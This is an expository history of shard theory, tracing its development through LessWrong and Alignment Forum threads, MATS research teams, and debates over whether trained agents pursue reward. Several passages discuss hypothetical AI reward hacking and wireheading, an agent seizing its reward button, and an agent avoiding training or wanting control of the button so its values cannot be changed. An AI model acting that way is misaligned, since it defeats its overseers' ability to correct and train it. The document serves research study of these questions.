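# How shard theory developed: LessWrong posts, public critiques and in-person research teams

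## The forum, the research programme and the question

Shard theory is an account of how reinforcement learning (learning from reward) gives people, and perhaps AI systems, values that are active in some situations and dormant in others. Starting in July 2022, Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, set it out with colleagues on two linked web forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Nearly all the public writing about it consists of posts and comments. But the authors credit private conversations for some of the central ideas, and research teams in Berkeley did much of the later work, so people can disagree about where the theory took shape.

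CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice of the work, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers reward in the brain, and learning then strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. Over time, the person develops an influence on their later decisions that is strong around friends and weak elsewhere. In shard theory, a shard is a learned, context-dependent influence of this kind.

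### Two forums on one database

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog for people who want to reason better. Much of its writing is about AI because Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, and his essays attracted readers interested in both subjects. Users publish posts, and readers discuss them in threaded comments. Votes on each post or comment add up to a score called karma. According to LessWrong's FAQ, an upvote should mean "I want to see more of this", and votes from users with more karma count for more. Karma therefore reflects what established users found worth reading rather than what they believed. In July 2022, when the shard theory series began, the site was trying out a separate agree/disagree vote on comments.

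Each week the moderators pick about three posts to curate. A curated post gets a star, a place on the front page and an email to subscribers, who numbered more than 30,000 by January 2025. Authors with 2,000 karma can delete comments on their front-page posts and ban people from commenting there, so a thread is good evidence of what people wrote and when, but it may be incomplete.

The LessWrong team opened the AI Alignment Forum in 2018 for people who work on making AI systems pursue what their makers intend. According to MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), the designers wanted newcomers to take part and learn while established researchers kept a space for high-level discussion. Only members can post or comment there without review, and there were 50 to 100 of them according to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021). Everything they write there also appears automatically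 on LessWrong, though the two sites keep separate karma. Members can also promote LessWrong posts and comments to the Alignment Forum, and since August 2021 non-members have been able to submit work for a decision within three days.

The same FAQ argues that a forum with immediate publication and distributed rating serves a young field better than journals or conferences. Its rule of thumb is that anything you would bring up with a colleague in your lab or with someone at a research workshop belongs on the forum. So the founders meant the forum to absorb much of the informal talk that happens in person in other fields. Whether it did so for shard theory is an empirical question.

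*Shard Theory* (2022) is a series of twelve posts by Pope, Turner, Charles Foster and Logan Smith. In November 2025 its most popular post, Turner's "Reward is not the optimization target", had 378 karma and 127 comments on LessWrong, and 94 karma and 88 comments on the Alignment Forum. The twelve posts together had 617 comments on LessWrong and 366 on the stricter Alignment Forum, so roughly three in five comments were written by Alignment Forum members or promoted to that forum. The proportion varied widely between posts. Pope's post on evolution as an analogy for AI training had fifteen comments on LessWrong and one on the Alignment Forum. The comment totals include the authors' own replies, and they measure attention, not whether the comments changed the authors' views.

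LessWrong also has a slower check, the Annual Review, in which users reassess posts that are at least a year old. Users nominate posts for two weeks, and those with two preliminary votes go forward to four weeks of discussion. Only posts that receive at least one written review reach the final vote. That vote is quadratic, meaning each additional vote for the same post uses more of a user's allotment than the one before, so a user who backs one favourite heavily has little left for other posts. The 2022 posts, including all twelve entries in the shard theory series, came up for review in December 2023, when LessWrong asked users which posts had withstood "further and extended scrutiny". These reviews are useful evidence because their writers have had a year to find out whether an idea was any use to them.

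### Cohorts in Berkeley

MATS is a mentorship programme for people entering alignment research. It began as SERI MATS, named after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, with which it was associated. Pope, who had been a mentor, said in June 2023 on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP (2023) that about fifty people go to Berkeley, build their skills in fields related to alignment, and then spend roughly a summer on a project under an established researcher. Each intake is called a cohort, and each mentor in it has a small team. One of these, Team Shard, began with shard theory in the summer of 2022.

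Members of a research cohort get regular attention from a mentor and weeks of protected time, which they need to train a model or analyse its internals. Few people do that kind of work in a comment thread. But a cohort leaves little record until somebody writes up the work, and shard theory teams published much of theirs on LessWrong. The site is therefore an unreliable guide to where the work happened, because a result can appear there as a post even if forum discussion contributed nothing to it.

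### Reward, policy and update

Reinforcement learning has three parts that are easy to confuse. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) describes a robot whose trainer presses a button when it puts trash in a trash can. A simplified version has two possible actions, putting the trash in the can or idling, and one adjustable number, θ.

The *policy* is the rule that turns θ into behaviour. Let the robot bin the trash with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 50% when θ is 0. The *reward*, R, is the signal from the button: 1 for binned trash and 0 for idling. The *training update* is the change to θ afterwards. In the simplest policy gradient method the rule is:

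new θ = old θ + (step size) × R × (slope of the log-probability of the action taken)

If the robot bins the trash, the slope is 1 minus the current probability, or 0.5. With a step size of 1, θ rises to 0.5 and the probability of binning trash rises to about 62%. A second success raises it to about 71%. When the robot idles, R is 0 and θ doesn't change.

R appears in the update but not in the policy. The training code uses it as a multiplier, and the robot in this example has no input that would let it perceive R, so it can't want R. A real policy is a neural network with millions or billions of numbers in place of θ. Credit assignment determines which of those numbers a reward changes, and so which computations it strengthens. A network that large could come to represent the button and make plans about it. The toy example can't show whether training would also make the network care about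 the button, and much of the argument over shard theory is about whether it would.

### What shard theory argued against

In 2022, alignment researchers commonly pictured a capable AI as a maximizer, a system that scores possible plans against a single objective and carries out the best one. On this picture, safety splits into two problems, and Turner quotes their original definitions in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022). Outer alignment means matching the specified loss function (the score that training improves) to the goal the programmers intend. Inner alignment means matching the learned system's goal to that loss function. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, later defined both problems in terms of the finished model. The outer problem is to find a loss or reward function such that a model optimizing for it would be desirable,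 and the inner problem is to explain why training would produce a model that does optimize for it.

The trash robot can have an outer or an inner failure. Suppose an automatic camera presses the button whenever the floor looks clean. A robot that maximizes button presses may do best by covering the lens, which is an outer failure. If every bin in training was blue, the robot might instead end up seeking blue objects, which is an inner failure. If the robot is a strong maximizer, even a small gap between its goal and what people want is dangerous, because a powerful search over plans will tend to find it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, described the corresponding strategy as first developing an objective that captures what humans want well enough, then building a system that has internalized that objective and optimizes for nothing else.

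Turner objected to both steps. He compared a loss function to a chisel, which shapes a network but does not have to resemble the result. He also argued that human values are the only human-compatible values anyone has seen arise in a general intelligence, and that people did not form them by adopting their brain's reward signal as their goal.

There is decent evidence that the picture Turner was attacking was widespread, though he had some reason to portray it as universal. He admitted that he had found the outer/inner split appealing himself, and that he had believed agents optimize reward even after a PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning. Posting as TurnTrout, he published a separate appendix quoting passages he rejected from "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe, which he called influential. One passage cites evolution as a precedent,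 because natural selection optimized for genetic fitness and produced humans who do not explicitly pursue it.

Turner cites several researchers who dissented. Richard Ngo had already written that samples drawn from an objective function shape an agent's motivations, whereas the usual view was that the function defines them. Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, had pointed out part of the error about reward. Christiano said in the same interview Turner quotes that he didn't think one could look at a system and label one part outer alignment and another inner. It seems fair to call outer and inner alignment the default vocabulary of 2022, but not every researcher believed the maximizer picture, which makes it harder to assess any claim that shard theory was original.

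### Four kinds of work

"Did LessWrong develop shard theory?" is too vague to answer, because "develop" covers at least four activities: originating a claim, changing a position someone has already stated, producing evidence, and spreading the idea to new people. A setting can be good at one of these and useless at another, and each leaves different traces. The question becomes testable when it is limited to one claim and one activity at a time.

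Acknowledgements are usually the best record of where a claim originated. If a claim came from a public thread, there should be a dated comment that precedes the post, or a line thanking a commenter. Turner opens *Reward is not the optimization target* by crediting "many conversations with Quintin Pope" and adds that he isn't sure which of them came up with the idea. This is fairly strong evidence that the claim came from conversation rather than public threads, since authors rarely volunteer such uncertainty about their own best-known point. Most acknowledgements are less informative. In his essay on inner and outer alignment, Turner thanks Pope for ideas and feedback, David Udell for brainstorming, and eleven more people for feedback, without indicating who contributed arguments and who made minor corrections. The list includes Hubinger and Christiano, whose framing the essay criticizes.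 They had evidently commented before it was published, so a quiet thread under a post of this kind does not show that nobody objected.

When people change their position on the forums, they often leave a dated edit or a concession in the comments. *Reward is not the optimization target* has two such edits. In November 2022 Turner withdrew a statement about what reward reinforces in policy gradient methods, noting that it was "not true in general", and in September 2023 he limited the post's scope to one family of algorithms. An edit records what changed and when, but often not who prompted the change. A concession in a thread makes this clearer because it appears directly beneath the argument that prompted it. Most concessions made in person go unrecorded, so the surviving record is weighted towards the forums.

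Authors' affiliations help show who ran the experiments behind a piece of evidence, and under what arrangement. *Shard Theory*, Udell's overview of August 2022, opens with a line identifying it as the work of Team Shard at SERI MATS, under the mentor John Wentworth. Such a line shows which cohort did the work but not where the idea came from, since a team in Berkeley may well be testing something its mentor first read in a comment.

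Spread is the easiest to observe and the easiest to overrate. Karma, curation and review votes are evidence of it, as are links from later posts, especially those by people with no tie to the original group. LessWrong's list of posts linking to *Reward is not the optimization target* runs from a survey of technical alignment work in August 2022 to a post on predicting AI motivations in December 2025. More than three years of use is a real sign of reach, but several of the linking posts are Turner's own work and should not count towards it. These include the essay on inner and outer alignment and "The shard theory of human values", which he wrote with Pope.

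Some of the work belongs to neither the forums nor the cohorts. Drafts circulated among friends before publication, and the group had its own Discord server. Pope invited the podcast's listeners to join it, but people who read only the forums would not see its messages. He said that by June 2023 the server had become less active because most shard theory projects had moved to a private Slack workspace attached to MATS. The Slack workspace belongs with the cohorts, but the Discord server, the drafts and the early conversations between Pope and Turner are a third setting. Turner's post at a Berkeley research centre does not by itself make those conversations cohort work.

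## Conversations, drafts and the first team, to August 2022

Shard theory had a name and a research team before Pope and Turner published their main statement of it in September 2022. Drafts had been circulating for months by then, and the two authors remarked that the term had become overloaded before it was publicly defined. David Udell, a member of the first team, joked in his status report of 9 August 2022 that people at effective altruism gatherings, where many AI safety researchers meet, spoke the name "in hushed, mildly confused tones".

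According to Filan's introduction of him on AXRP, Pope worked with Xiaoli Fern at Oregon State on applying language-processing techniques to data about the classification and DNA of organisms. Alignment was apparently not his doctoral subject, but it was much closer to Turner's work at CHAI. Pope and colleagues credit their series to four authors, but the first eight posts carry only Turner's name, Pope's or both. The other two, Charles Foster and Logan Smith, must have contributed mostly in other ways. A little of this is visible, since both gave Udell feedback on a draft and a commenter called Logan, evidently Smith, defended the theory in the threads.

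The dates suggest that the summer team did not originate the core ideas. Udell wrote in August that the team had begun its research "this past month", but Turner and Pope were already publishing the series by mid-July. Turner also traced the argument about reward to his conversations with Pope. Pope then joined the team, however, so its work can't be fully separated from his and Turner's. Udell described the group as confined to Wentworth's programme only on paper, with connections across the Berkeley alignment community.

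### What they took from Steven Byrnes

One premise came from public writing, a series of posts by Byrnes on brain-like AI. Byrnes divided the brain into two parts. A Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out knowing almost nothing and learns during life. A Steering Subsystem, which evolution wired in advance, supplies rewards and basic drives. Pope and Turner adopted the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Pope later qualified this on AXRP, saying that the genome does specify how cortical regions are structured at birth, but that this specification contains little information about behaviour.

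Shard theory depends on the premise that the brain learns its values under the influence of a few crude rewards. If so, a childhood and a training run are at least the same kind of process, and one can ask which rewards led to which values. Studying human upbringing would reveal little about training a neural network if genes wrote adult values directly into the brain.

Byrnes's model also includes what he calls Thought Assessors, which the shard theorists were slower to absorb. An assessor learns to predict something the hardwired circuitry can check. For example, a person reading a menu starts to salivate because an assessor has learned that thoughts of this kind tend to come before food. The thoughts are complex, but the circuitry only has to check whether there is food in the mouth. In the comments on Udell's overview, a reader argued that the brain therefore does score thoughts. One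 of the group replied that until very recently they hadn't felt they had a good model of that part. They added that the assessor still responds to what a thought predicts, not to what it is about. The separate argument about genes and learned values starts from this distinction.

Byrnes was also among the people Udell thanked for feedback on the overview, so he influenced the theory through both public posts and private comments on a draft. The posts are good evidence that the forums supplied an important premise, though as a source of existing writing rather than a place for debate.

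### The case for studying people

The series opened on 14 July 2022 with "Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment", by Turner and Pope. It addressed a standard unsolved puzzle in alignment, how to build an AI that cares about real diamonds rather than, say, a high reading on a diamond counter. They argued that because some people do care about real diamonds, some process must produce that caring. Researchers who study how people acquire it are therefore looking for something that certainly exists, while a promising idea for a new kind of AI might not work. Turner said he had written the post "as someone who previously needed to read it".

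The argument establishes that there is something to find, but not that researchers can find it by thinking about human psychology or that engineers could reproduce it afterwards.

Pope later gave AXRP two reasons for the same research. The weaker reason is that anyone who wants to align AI with human values should know what those values are and how they change. The stronger reason is that copying the process that forms human values may be the best way to give them to an AI. He compared this to reproducing a painting. A photograph captures the colours more exactly than a human copyist can, but it misses the texture of the brushwork and the smell of the paint. The copyist gets every visible detail slightly wrong but may still reproduce features that nobody thought to list. Pope worried about missing such features of human values.

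Filan objected that a camera gives much finer control, and that engineers usually decide what they want from a product and design it accordingly. He asked why one shouldn't look for a method that pulls an AI towards whatever its users want. Pope replied that he didn't think such a method existed. In his view, goals come more or less exclusively from learning systems, and nobody has another engineering approach that works at all. That is a reasonable point about the state of the field, but it isn't evidence that a copied process would produce human values in a machine with a different body and upbringing.

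Commenters on the July post criticised the inference from people to AI. One said that selection pressure had given humans empathy and that an artificial system would not undergo the same pressure, so any strategy relying on empathy was hopelessly naive. A respondent replied that the same argument would rule out aeroplanes, which fly without having evolved to. The respondent added that citing selection pressure stops people from asking how the trait works in an individual brain. This seems right as far as it goes, since evolution explains why humans have a learning process that produces kindness, but one can still ask what that process is.

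A second commenter made the more serious objection that human learning is full of misalignment. Someone who grows up among trustworthy people and then moves somewhere less safe is easy to exploit. A gay man in a hostile environment may learn to present himself as heterosexual while he gathers the means to leave. The environment has changed his behaviour but not what he wants, and people fear that training will do the same to an AI.

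Smith answered that a mismatch between people and their reward circuitry is a good thing. If a button killed everyone else but maximized the reward signal in your brain, you probably wouldn't press it, because you value other people and not just the signal. Pope agreed that people are typically misaligned with reward in this sense. He claimed only that there is a predictable relationship between what a learner is rewarded for and what it comes to value. He added that if learners reliably ended up wanting reward itself, a powerful AI would probably seize control of its own reward signal as soon as it could.

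The commenter replied that they now considered shard theory more viable as an alignment strategy, though they were still confused about large parts of it. Pope had clarified his position without changing it, and his answer didn't resolve the example of concealment. A hidden desire might well be predictable from someone's history, but an overseer who sees only behaviour could still miss it. Pope also asserted the predictable relationship without demonstrating it.

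In another exchange, a defender of the post told a sceptic that arguing might not be worthwhile until the sceptic had read the posts that explained the mechanisms, "the genome post and future ones". The public discussion lagged behind the private one because some of the reasoning that had persuaded the programme's supporters was not yet on the site in July.

### Udell's overview

Udell published the first full explanation on 11 August. It is dense, and a proponent in the comments called it "shard theory 201" rather than an introduction. Its central example is a baby who happens to get a lollipop into its mouth. The sugar triggers hardwired reward circuitry, which can't detect which thoughts led to the lollipop. Udell suggested the circuitry might use a rule as crude as strengthening every computation active in the last 30 seconds, minus those active just before that. The next time the baby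 sees a red disk, it is more likely to reach for it. If crying brings the lollipop closer, crying is strengthened too, and the two behaviours join into a larger shard.

A rule this imprecise strengthens many things at once. Random twitches are occasionally strengthened, but they don't reliably come before reward, so they remain isolated tics. Anything that does reliably come before reward keeps getting stronger. Udell therefore predicted that a simple agent will come to value many proxies for reward (features of its training environment that correlate with reward), provided it can represent them.

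His account of smarter agents is more speculative. He proposed that once shards include a model of the world, they can be treated as parties to a negotiation. He gave the example of someone who turns down a place at a top law school because the environment there would feed an egotistical streak, even though the pay from a prestigious legal career would serve their other goals. He gave the same explanation for why people avoid heroin. A commenter pointed out that any agent that wants to preserve its current goals would refuse in both cases, whether those goals formed a coalition or a single fixed utility function. This is a good objection, because the examples count against the view that people simply pursue reward but don't favour shards over the other alternatives. Udell's example of a person who carefully avoids bars but binges on entering one is better evidence, because the behaviour depends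 on context as the theory requires, though ordinary theories of habit and temptation also predict it.

A proponent in the thread offered a clearer test of whether the theory rules anything out. In obedience experiments, people follow cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. According to shard theory, they do this because past rewards reinforced deference around similar figures, so it would count against the theory if people became equally deferential around chihuahuas.

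Udell also thought one fact might falsify the theory. People seem to get better with age at recognizing their past mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and without any new punishment, but hardwired circuitry should not benefit from this wisdom. He suggested that shards might influence what the brain practises predicting, and so strengthen themselves or weaken rivals, but he called this explanation incomplete. In the comments he considered denying that people can uproot a value by reflection alone. Other readers saw less of a problem, since people model the world better as they gain experience.

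Shard theory offered the hope that alignment could succeed partially. An AI that acquired some human values among many strange ones would contain something that bargained on humanity's behalf. A commenter asked what would stop the other shards from eliminating the human ones, and the reply was that only the human shards' own success in the struggle would. The optimism depends on that success, and the overview contains no calculation of the odds. Udell himself wrote that, on priors, the attempt was "probably not going to pan out".

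### Experiments on a theory still in draft

The core team under Wentworth consisted of Udell, Michael Einhorn and Pope. Udell's status report listed three jobs for the team: explain the theory and register its predictions in advance, test those predictions on reinforcement learning agents, and develop better tools for looking inside language models. He described the report as a quick summary and said results would follow.

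Karolis Ramanauskas, who was not on the team, had already supplied the first piece of evidence by testing an OpenAI agent that played Minecraft. At its best, the agent could craft a diamond pickaxe in four minutes. The intermediate steps, such as collecting wood and making simpler tools, are normally on the shortest route to the pickaxe, so ordinary play can't show whether the agent values those steps or only the result. Ramanauskas gave the agent a full stack of diamonds at the start, and it still punched trees and made basic tools.

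Udell welcomed the result but said that even a perfect version would give one bit of evidence. This version had a serious confound. OpenAI had used shaped reward, which gave the agent smaller rewards for the intermediate steps, so even an agent that cared only about reward would have had a reason to carry them out. The agent was also unreliable enough that it may just have been blundering. In addition, a diamond pickaxe requires sticks, which come from wood, so the agent needed a tree unless it also started with sticks. That would explain the punching, though not all the basic tools.

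The agent was hard to run and harder to train further, so the team turned to CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. By August they had an agent that played it well. They planned to put it in unfamiliar levels and find out which of three things it valued:

- only the coin
- a small handful of the features that had gone along with the coin in training
- all such features

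Shard theory mostly predicted the last outcome, and Udell said the first would come very close to falsifying it.

The test described in the comments would place several of these features in a level so that going to one means a detour away from another, then vary the distances. If the agent gives up progress towards one feature to reach a second, it must care about the second to some degree, and if it never makes a detour for a feature, it has not come to value it. The first inference is stronger than the second, because an agent may ignore a feature it doesn't recognize in an unfamiliar place. The test would therefore need a check on what the agent can perceive.

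A commenter then asked whether the middle outcome referred to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an existing paper in which a CoinRun agent ran to the right-hand end of the level instead of fetching the coin. The team said yes and admitted that they had not properly considered this result during early planning. The result already suggested that the falsifying outcome was unlikely under that style of training, so the planned experiment was less likely to falsify the theory than it sounded. The team said they would otherwise have replicated the result and varied the training conditions, but they were switching to text adventures, games played entirely in words. They expected to learn much more about how training shapes values from language models tuned with reinforcement learning.

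The team had already started working with language models. It reported replicating some core results of the ROME paper, which studied where a GPT-style model stores facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. After further training on sentences about values, the team's model appeared to store facts from those sentences in the same place. A reader objected that finding where a model recalls an object's properties is far from finding and editing a value. A model can store the sentence "honesty is good" without being any more honest. The next step was to make the model reason aloud so that researchers could observe its shards operating.

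A follow-up post, *The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme*, centred on language models and proposed using what the experiments taught to instil a chosen value in a powerful one. A commenter asked why a general theory of learning should specialize in language models, and doubted that reading a model's written reasoning could ever reveal enough. The choice had a practical motive, as Udell had written that complicated reinforcement learning setups are very hard to get working, whereas supervised learning is well established. The drawback was that a model trained on fixed text does not influence what it sees next, whereas the shards in his overview grow by steering the learner towards more reward.

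The most important criticism of the status report applied to every agent on the list. A commenter said that anyone in machine learning would expect a simple agent to follow rough heuristics that had worked in training. The commenter argued that if shard theory was wrong, it would be because smarter systems abandon those early proxies and aim at something else, and an agent made of if-then rules can't show whether that happens. The team's best answer came in reply to a different question. They were betting that training conditions determine in a regular way which values form, and that they could predict the pattern beforehand. Experiments on simple agents could test that bet, but success would have supported only Udell's claims about simple learners and provided almost no evidence about his account of negotiation among intelligent shards.

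None of these projects produced the result the team had described. The Minecraft evidence remained a single observation by an outsider, and the team dropped CoinRun before running the three-way test. The text adventures apparently never led to a published finding. Posts linking to Udell's overview continue into 2026, but none of the prominent ones announces such a result in its title. The language model work got as far as a partial replication. The 2023 cohort resumed the experimental programme with a maze-solving network and GPT-2.

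## The claim that reward is not what trained agents pursue

Turner published *Reward is not the optimization target* in July 2022, when Team Shard had barely started work. Much of shard theory depends on the essay's claim, because if reinforcement learning normally produces agents that want reward, it hardly matters which other values training might also produce. Several well-known alignment researchers objected in the comments, and Turner answered most of them there, so the discussion is a good place to see how far public criticism changed the theory.

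### The argument of the essay

Turner first defined a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and would also reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, it would choose the reward signal for eating pizza, with no pizza, over pizza with no reward signal. Because the definition is about choices, an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward internally.

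The title covers two claims, and the second could be true even if the first is false. The first is a forecast that deep reinforcement learning agents "will not come to intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal". The second is Turner's view that reward is a number that training code uses to change a network, unlike a utility function, which ranks outcomes as better or worse. He suggested calling reward a "cognition-updater" to avoid the connotation of pleasure.

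Turner's case for the forecast starts with the example of someone eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it: that the shop is nearby, that it would be fun to see friends, that the slice should go in the mouth. None of these thoughts is about reward, so the person becomes more inclined to go out for pizza but no more inclined to seek reward itself. If the person had been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", the meal would have strengthened that thought too. Turner accepted that this was one way to become a wireheader, an agent that pursues the reward signal itself.

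Turner then returned to the robot whose trainer presses a button when it bins trash. If the robot came to understand what the button does, that knowledge would not give it a new motive. Past rewards strengthened computations about trash, and the robot would use those computations to judge the plan of seizing the button. Carrying out the plan would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves trash on the floor, which is a bad outcome by its present standards. Turner thought people mostly avoid wireheading for the same reason.

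This doesn't make the robot safe. Pope remarked in a footnote that it would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse.

In another footnote, Turner conceded that he thought most people, given a choice between the pleasure of pizza without the pizza and the pizza without the pleasure, would take the pleasure. That is close to the choice he had used to define a reward optimizer. He said he didn't think pleasure was the same as the brain's reward signal, and he expected intelligent agents to care about reward as a weaker, secondary value. His claim therefore allows agents to value reward, as long as they don't primarily pursue it.

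Some reinforcement learning theorems guarantee an optimal policy under certain conditions. Value iteration, for instance, keeps a table of how good each state is and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If cocaine on the other side of the world gives an enormous reward, that value eventually reaches the state you are in now, and the optimal policy is to go and get the cocaine. Turner replied that no real agent meets the conditions. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself, and one that explores selectively may never try cocaine.

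### The update rule with the button in reach

A commenter called vonnik said that reinforcement learning agents optimize reward by definition. Turner answered with the basic policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) × R(τ) ]

Here τ is one run sampled from the current policy, R(τ) is the reward for that run, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the policy's probability for the action taken at step t. J is the average reward over runs. Following this gradient gives the two-action robot's update rule, extended to runs of many steps.

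To see what this implies for wireheading, suppose the robot can bin the trash for a reward of 1, idle for 0, or press the button itself for 10. It picks each option with probability proportional to e raised to that option's score. The scores start at 0, 0 and −5, so the robot bins trash 49.8% of the time, idles 49.8% and presses the button 0.34%. With a step size of 1, the rule adds R × (1 − p) to the score of the chosen option and subtracts R × p from the score of each other option, where p is the probability of the option whose score is changing.

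Suppose the robot bins the trash. The score for binning rises to 0.50, the score for idling falls to −0.50, and the score for pressing the button falls to just below −5. The robot now bins trash 73% of the time and presses the button 0.30% of the time. Pressing the button gives ten times the reward of binning, yet the update made it less likely because the rule updates the scores based on the action the robot took.

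But if the robot presses the button once at the start, its score rises by almost 10 and the probability of pressing jumps above 99.9%. At the starting rate, the robot would press it about once in 300 runs. The gradient averaged over all possible runs does favour the button. So the toy example supports Turner only as long as the robot doesn't press the button.

Turner had anticipated this. He advised keeping the button away from the AI until the AI can model how pressing it would change the AI, just as parents keep cocaine away from a baby. Even an accidental press would strengthen the AI's tendency to press the button, but that isn't necessarily the same as caring about the number that follows. Three scores can't represent that difference, though a large network might.

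### Christiano's counterargument

Paul Christiano agreed that policies learned by reinforcement learning are probably not purely optimizing anything. But he expected a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world to get more reward in training by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network step by step to improve its results, is imperfect, but he saw this difference in reward as a strong reason to expect it to favour reward-seeking. He also wondered why, on Turner's reasoning, GPT-3 ever learned to use the meanings of words, since no part of it processed meaning when training began.

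Turner replied that GPT-3 learned from examples that specified the right output, which reinforcement learning doesn't supply. He added that an agent rewarded for leaving a maze has to distinguish exits from walls to act well, but doesn't have to work out the value of a reward counter in some computer. This is plausible for a maze, but less convincing when a person or program grades the work, because predicting the grader's reaction may be part of doing well.

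Turner's main reply was that a clever agent influences its own training data. He imagined an agent whose past rewards came from raspberries and that now faces a maze with a blueberry at the end, worth a hundred times as much. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would turn it into a blueberry-seeker, it can stay out of the maze, and training can't update it on an experience it never has. Jacob Cannell, another commenter, found this bizarre, because an agent that can predict how a reward will change it can also predict the reward. He bet that EfficientZero, an existing algorithm that plans with a learned model, would go for the blueberry. Turner said he had only been showing how the agent could avoid the reward, and that he wasn't sure when it would.

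Byrnes made the best case for Turner's side. In the first few examples an agent meets, completing the task may correlate almost perfectly with reward, so the agent could come to want the task, the reward or both. If it happens to want the task and is already self-aware, it may try to avoid being changed. Lukas Finnveden objected that when people grade an AI's answers, the AI can nearly always score slightly better by working out what will please the grader, so the incentive to seek reward is present throughout training and doesn't depend on one unlikely discovery. Byrnes replied that this holds other things being equal, but that other features of training might still favour a policy that gets slightly less reward.

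Turner had asked for a mechanistic story of how a reward-seeking agent could arise, and Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, supplied one. In it, a curious agent that receives its reward as an input notices that this reward depends on its behaviour and asks itself whether increasing the reward would be good. At first it answers no, but a small change to the network that made "yes" more likely would increase its expected reward, so training favours that change. Pope objected that training can't favour it unless the agent sometimes answers yes. Matthew Gray, who posts as Vaniver, asked them to imagine a network with one parameter for how hard it tries to get reward, and expected the gradient to increase that parameter.

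Turner replied that Gray was assuming the network already had such a parameter. He also thought simpler habits learned earlier might already produce the rewarded behaviour, leaving little for a reward motive to improve on. They disagreed about what is inside a network early in training, and none of them had measurements of that.

Turner changed the essay in response to comments. Replying to Wei Dai, he admitted he had exaggerated in suggesting that people shouldn't even consider reward optimizers, and promised to edit the passage. Under Christiano's comment, he said that objections like the ones raised there had led to his November 2022 edit, in which he stopped saying that reward always reinforces the computations that came before it.

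Turner also greatly weakened a key sentence. He had originally written that agents which don't think about reward before getting it "will not become reward optimizers". In the new version, he wrote that credit assignment might connect a prediction of reward to an action and create a new motive, though he called this only one possible direction.

### Whether anyone had made the mistake

Richard Ngo thought Turner had stated a good point far too strongly, and that fewer people held the mistaken view than Turner supposed. Hubinger and Chris van Merwijk had co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on how a trained model can acquire an objective different from the one used to train it. Van Merwijk said the paper had already made the essay's basic point. Hubinger liked the essay but said it was false that most alignment researchers didn't already understand this.

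Turner answered that he kept meeting people who claimed to understand the point and then reasoned as if they didn't. He mentioned a senior researcher who had made the mistake in private correspondence and acknowledged it. His public example was *Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper in which David Silver, Richard Sutton and colleagues proposed that maximizing reward is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence. He said that specialists would have objected to the paper if they understood his point, but that he had searched for fifteen minutes and found nobody who had.

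Ngo read the same paper differently, as claiming that reward can be enough to produce intelligent behaviour whether or not the resulting agent wants reward. He proposed distinguishing the algorithm's target from the policy's target, and avoiding talk of what the "agent" optimizes, since that could mean either. For the trash robot, the algorithm's target is more reward per run, while the policy's target is whatever guides the robot's choices. Ngo compared this to how biologists can say that evolution optimizes for genetic fitness without thinking that people pursue it.

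After rechecking the paper, Turner conceded that he had misread part of it and hadn't been trying hard enough to interpret other people charitably. He provisionally withdrew the comment, though he still thought Sutton and his co-authors had missed the key points. Later he reread *Utility ≠ Reward*, an older essay he had cited in a footnote. He was "pleasantly surprised" and raised his estimate of how many people had understood.

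Ngo's terms also help interpret the textbook statements that Turner had collected in an appendix, which Filan defended as correct on their plainest reading. In one of them, the agent's job is to find a policy that maximizes reinforcement. The agent here is what searches for the policy, so the statement describes the algorithm and doesn't predict what the finished policy will pursue.

But some experts apparently held the stronger view. In a later review of his own essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner described a talk by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner. Turner had challenged Bengio on the claim that reinforcement learning trains reward maximizers, and Bengio was incredulous. A commenter suggested that Bengio had meant only that the training process aims to maximize reward. Turner was fairly sure Bengio had meant that trained policies would keep maximizing reward in unfamiliar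 situations, although Bengio later seemed to back away from this. We have only Turner's account of the conversation, but the mistake was probably more common than Hubinger allowed, even if *Reward is enough* was poor evidence of it.

### What selection for reward can tell you

Christiano's objection is a selection argument, one that infers what a system will want from what its training rewards. Turner had already argued in the essay that this inference fails for evolution, since people don't primarily want genetic fitness. He had also argued that if an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things.

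The dispute resumed in December 2022, when Lawrence Chan, posting as LawrenceC, published a summary of shard theory. Chan answered the red-object objection by arguing that as AIs train on more kinds of tasks, fewer accidental features will always coincide with reward. An agent that pursues red things will do badly when the goal is blue, while one that pursues some representation of reward will do well on every task. This seems to me the best form of the selection argument, because it explains why an objection that works for a small robot might fail for a general system.

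Byrnes replied that programmers don't want reward hacking, so they will try to design training that stops short of it. Chan countered that if they stop when a second measure looks good, they are in effect selecting for the sum of reward and that measure. Turner disagreed about the mechanism, arguing that a stopping rule sends no gradients through the network, so it can't build up computations the way reward does. The selection is also weak. If developers train a model from twelve random starting points and keep the best, the choice supplies at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits of selection.

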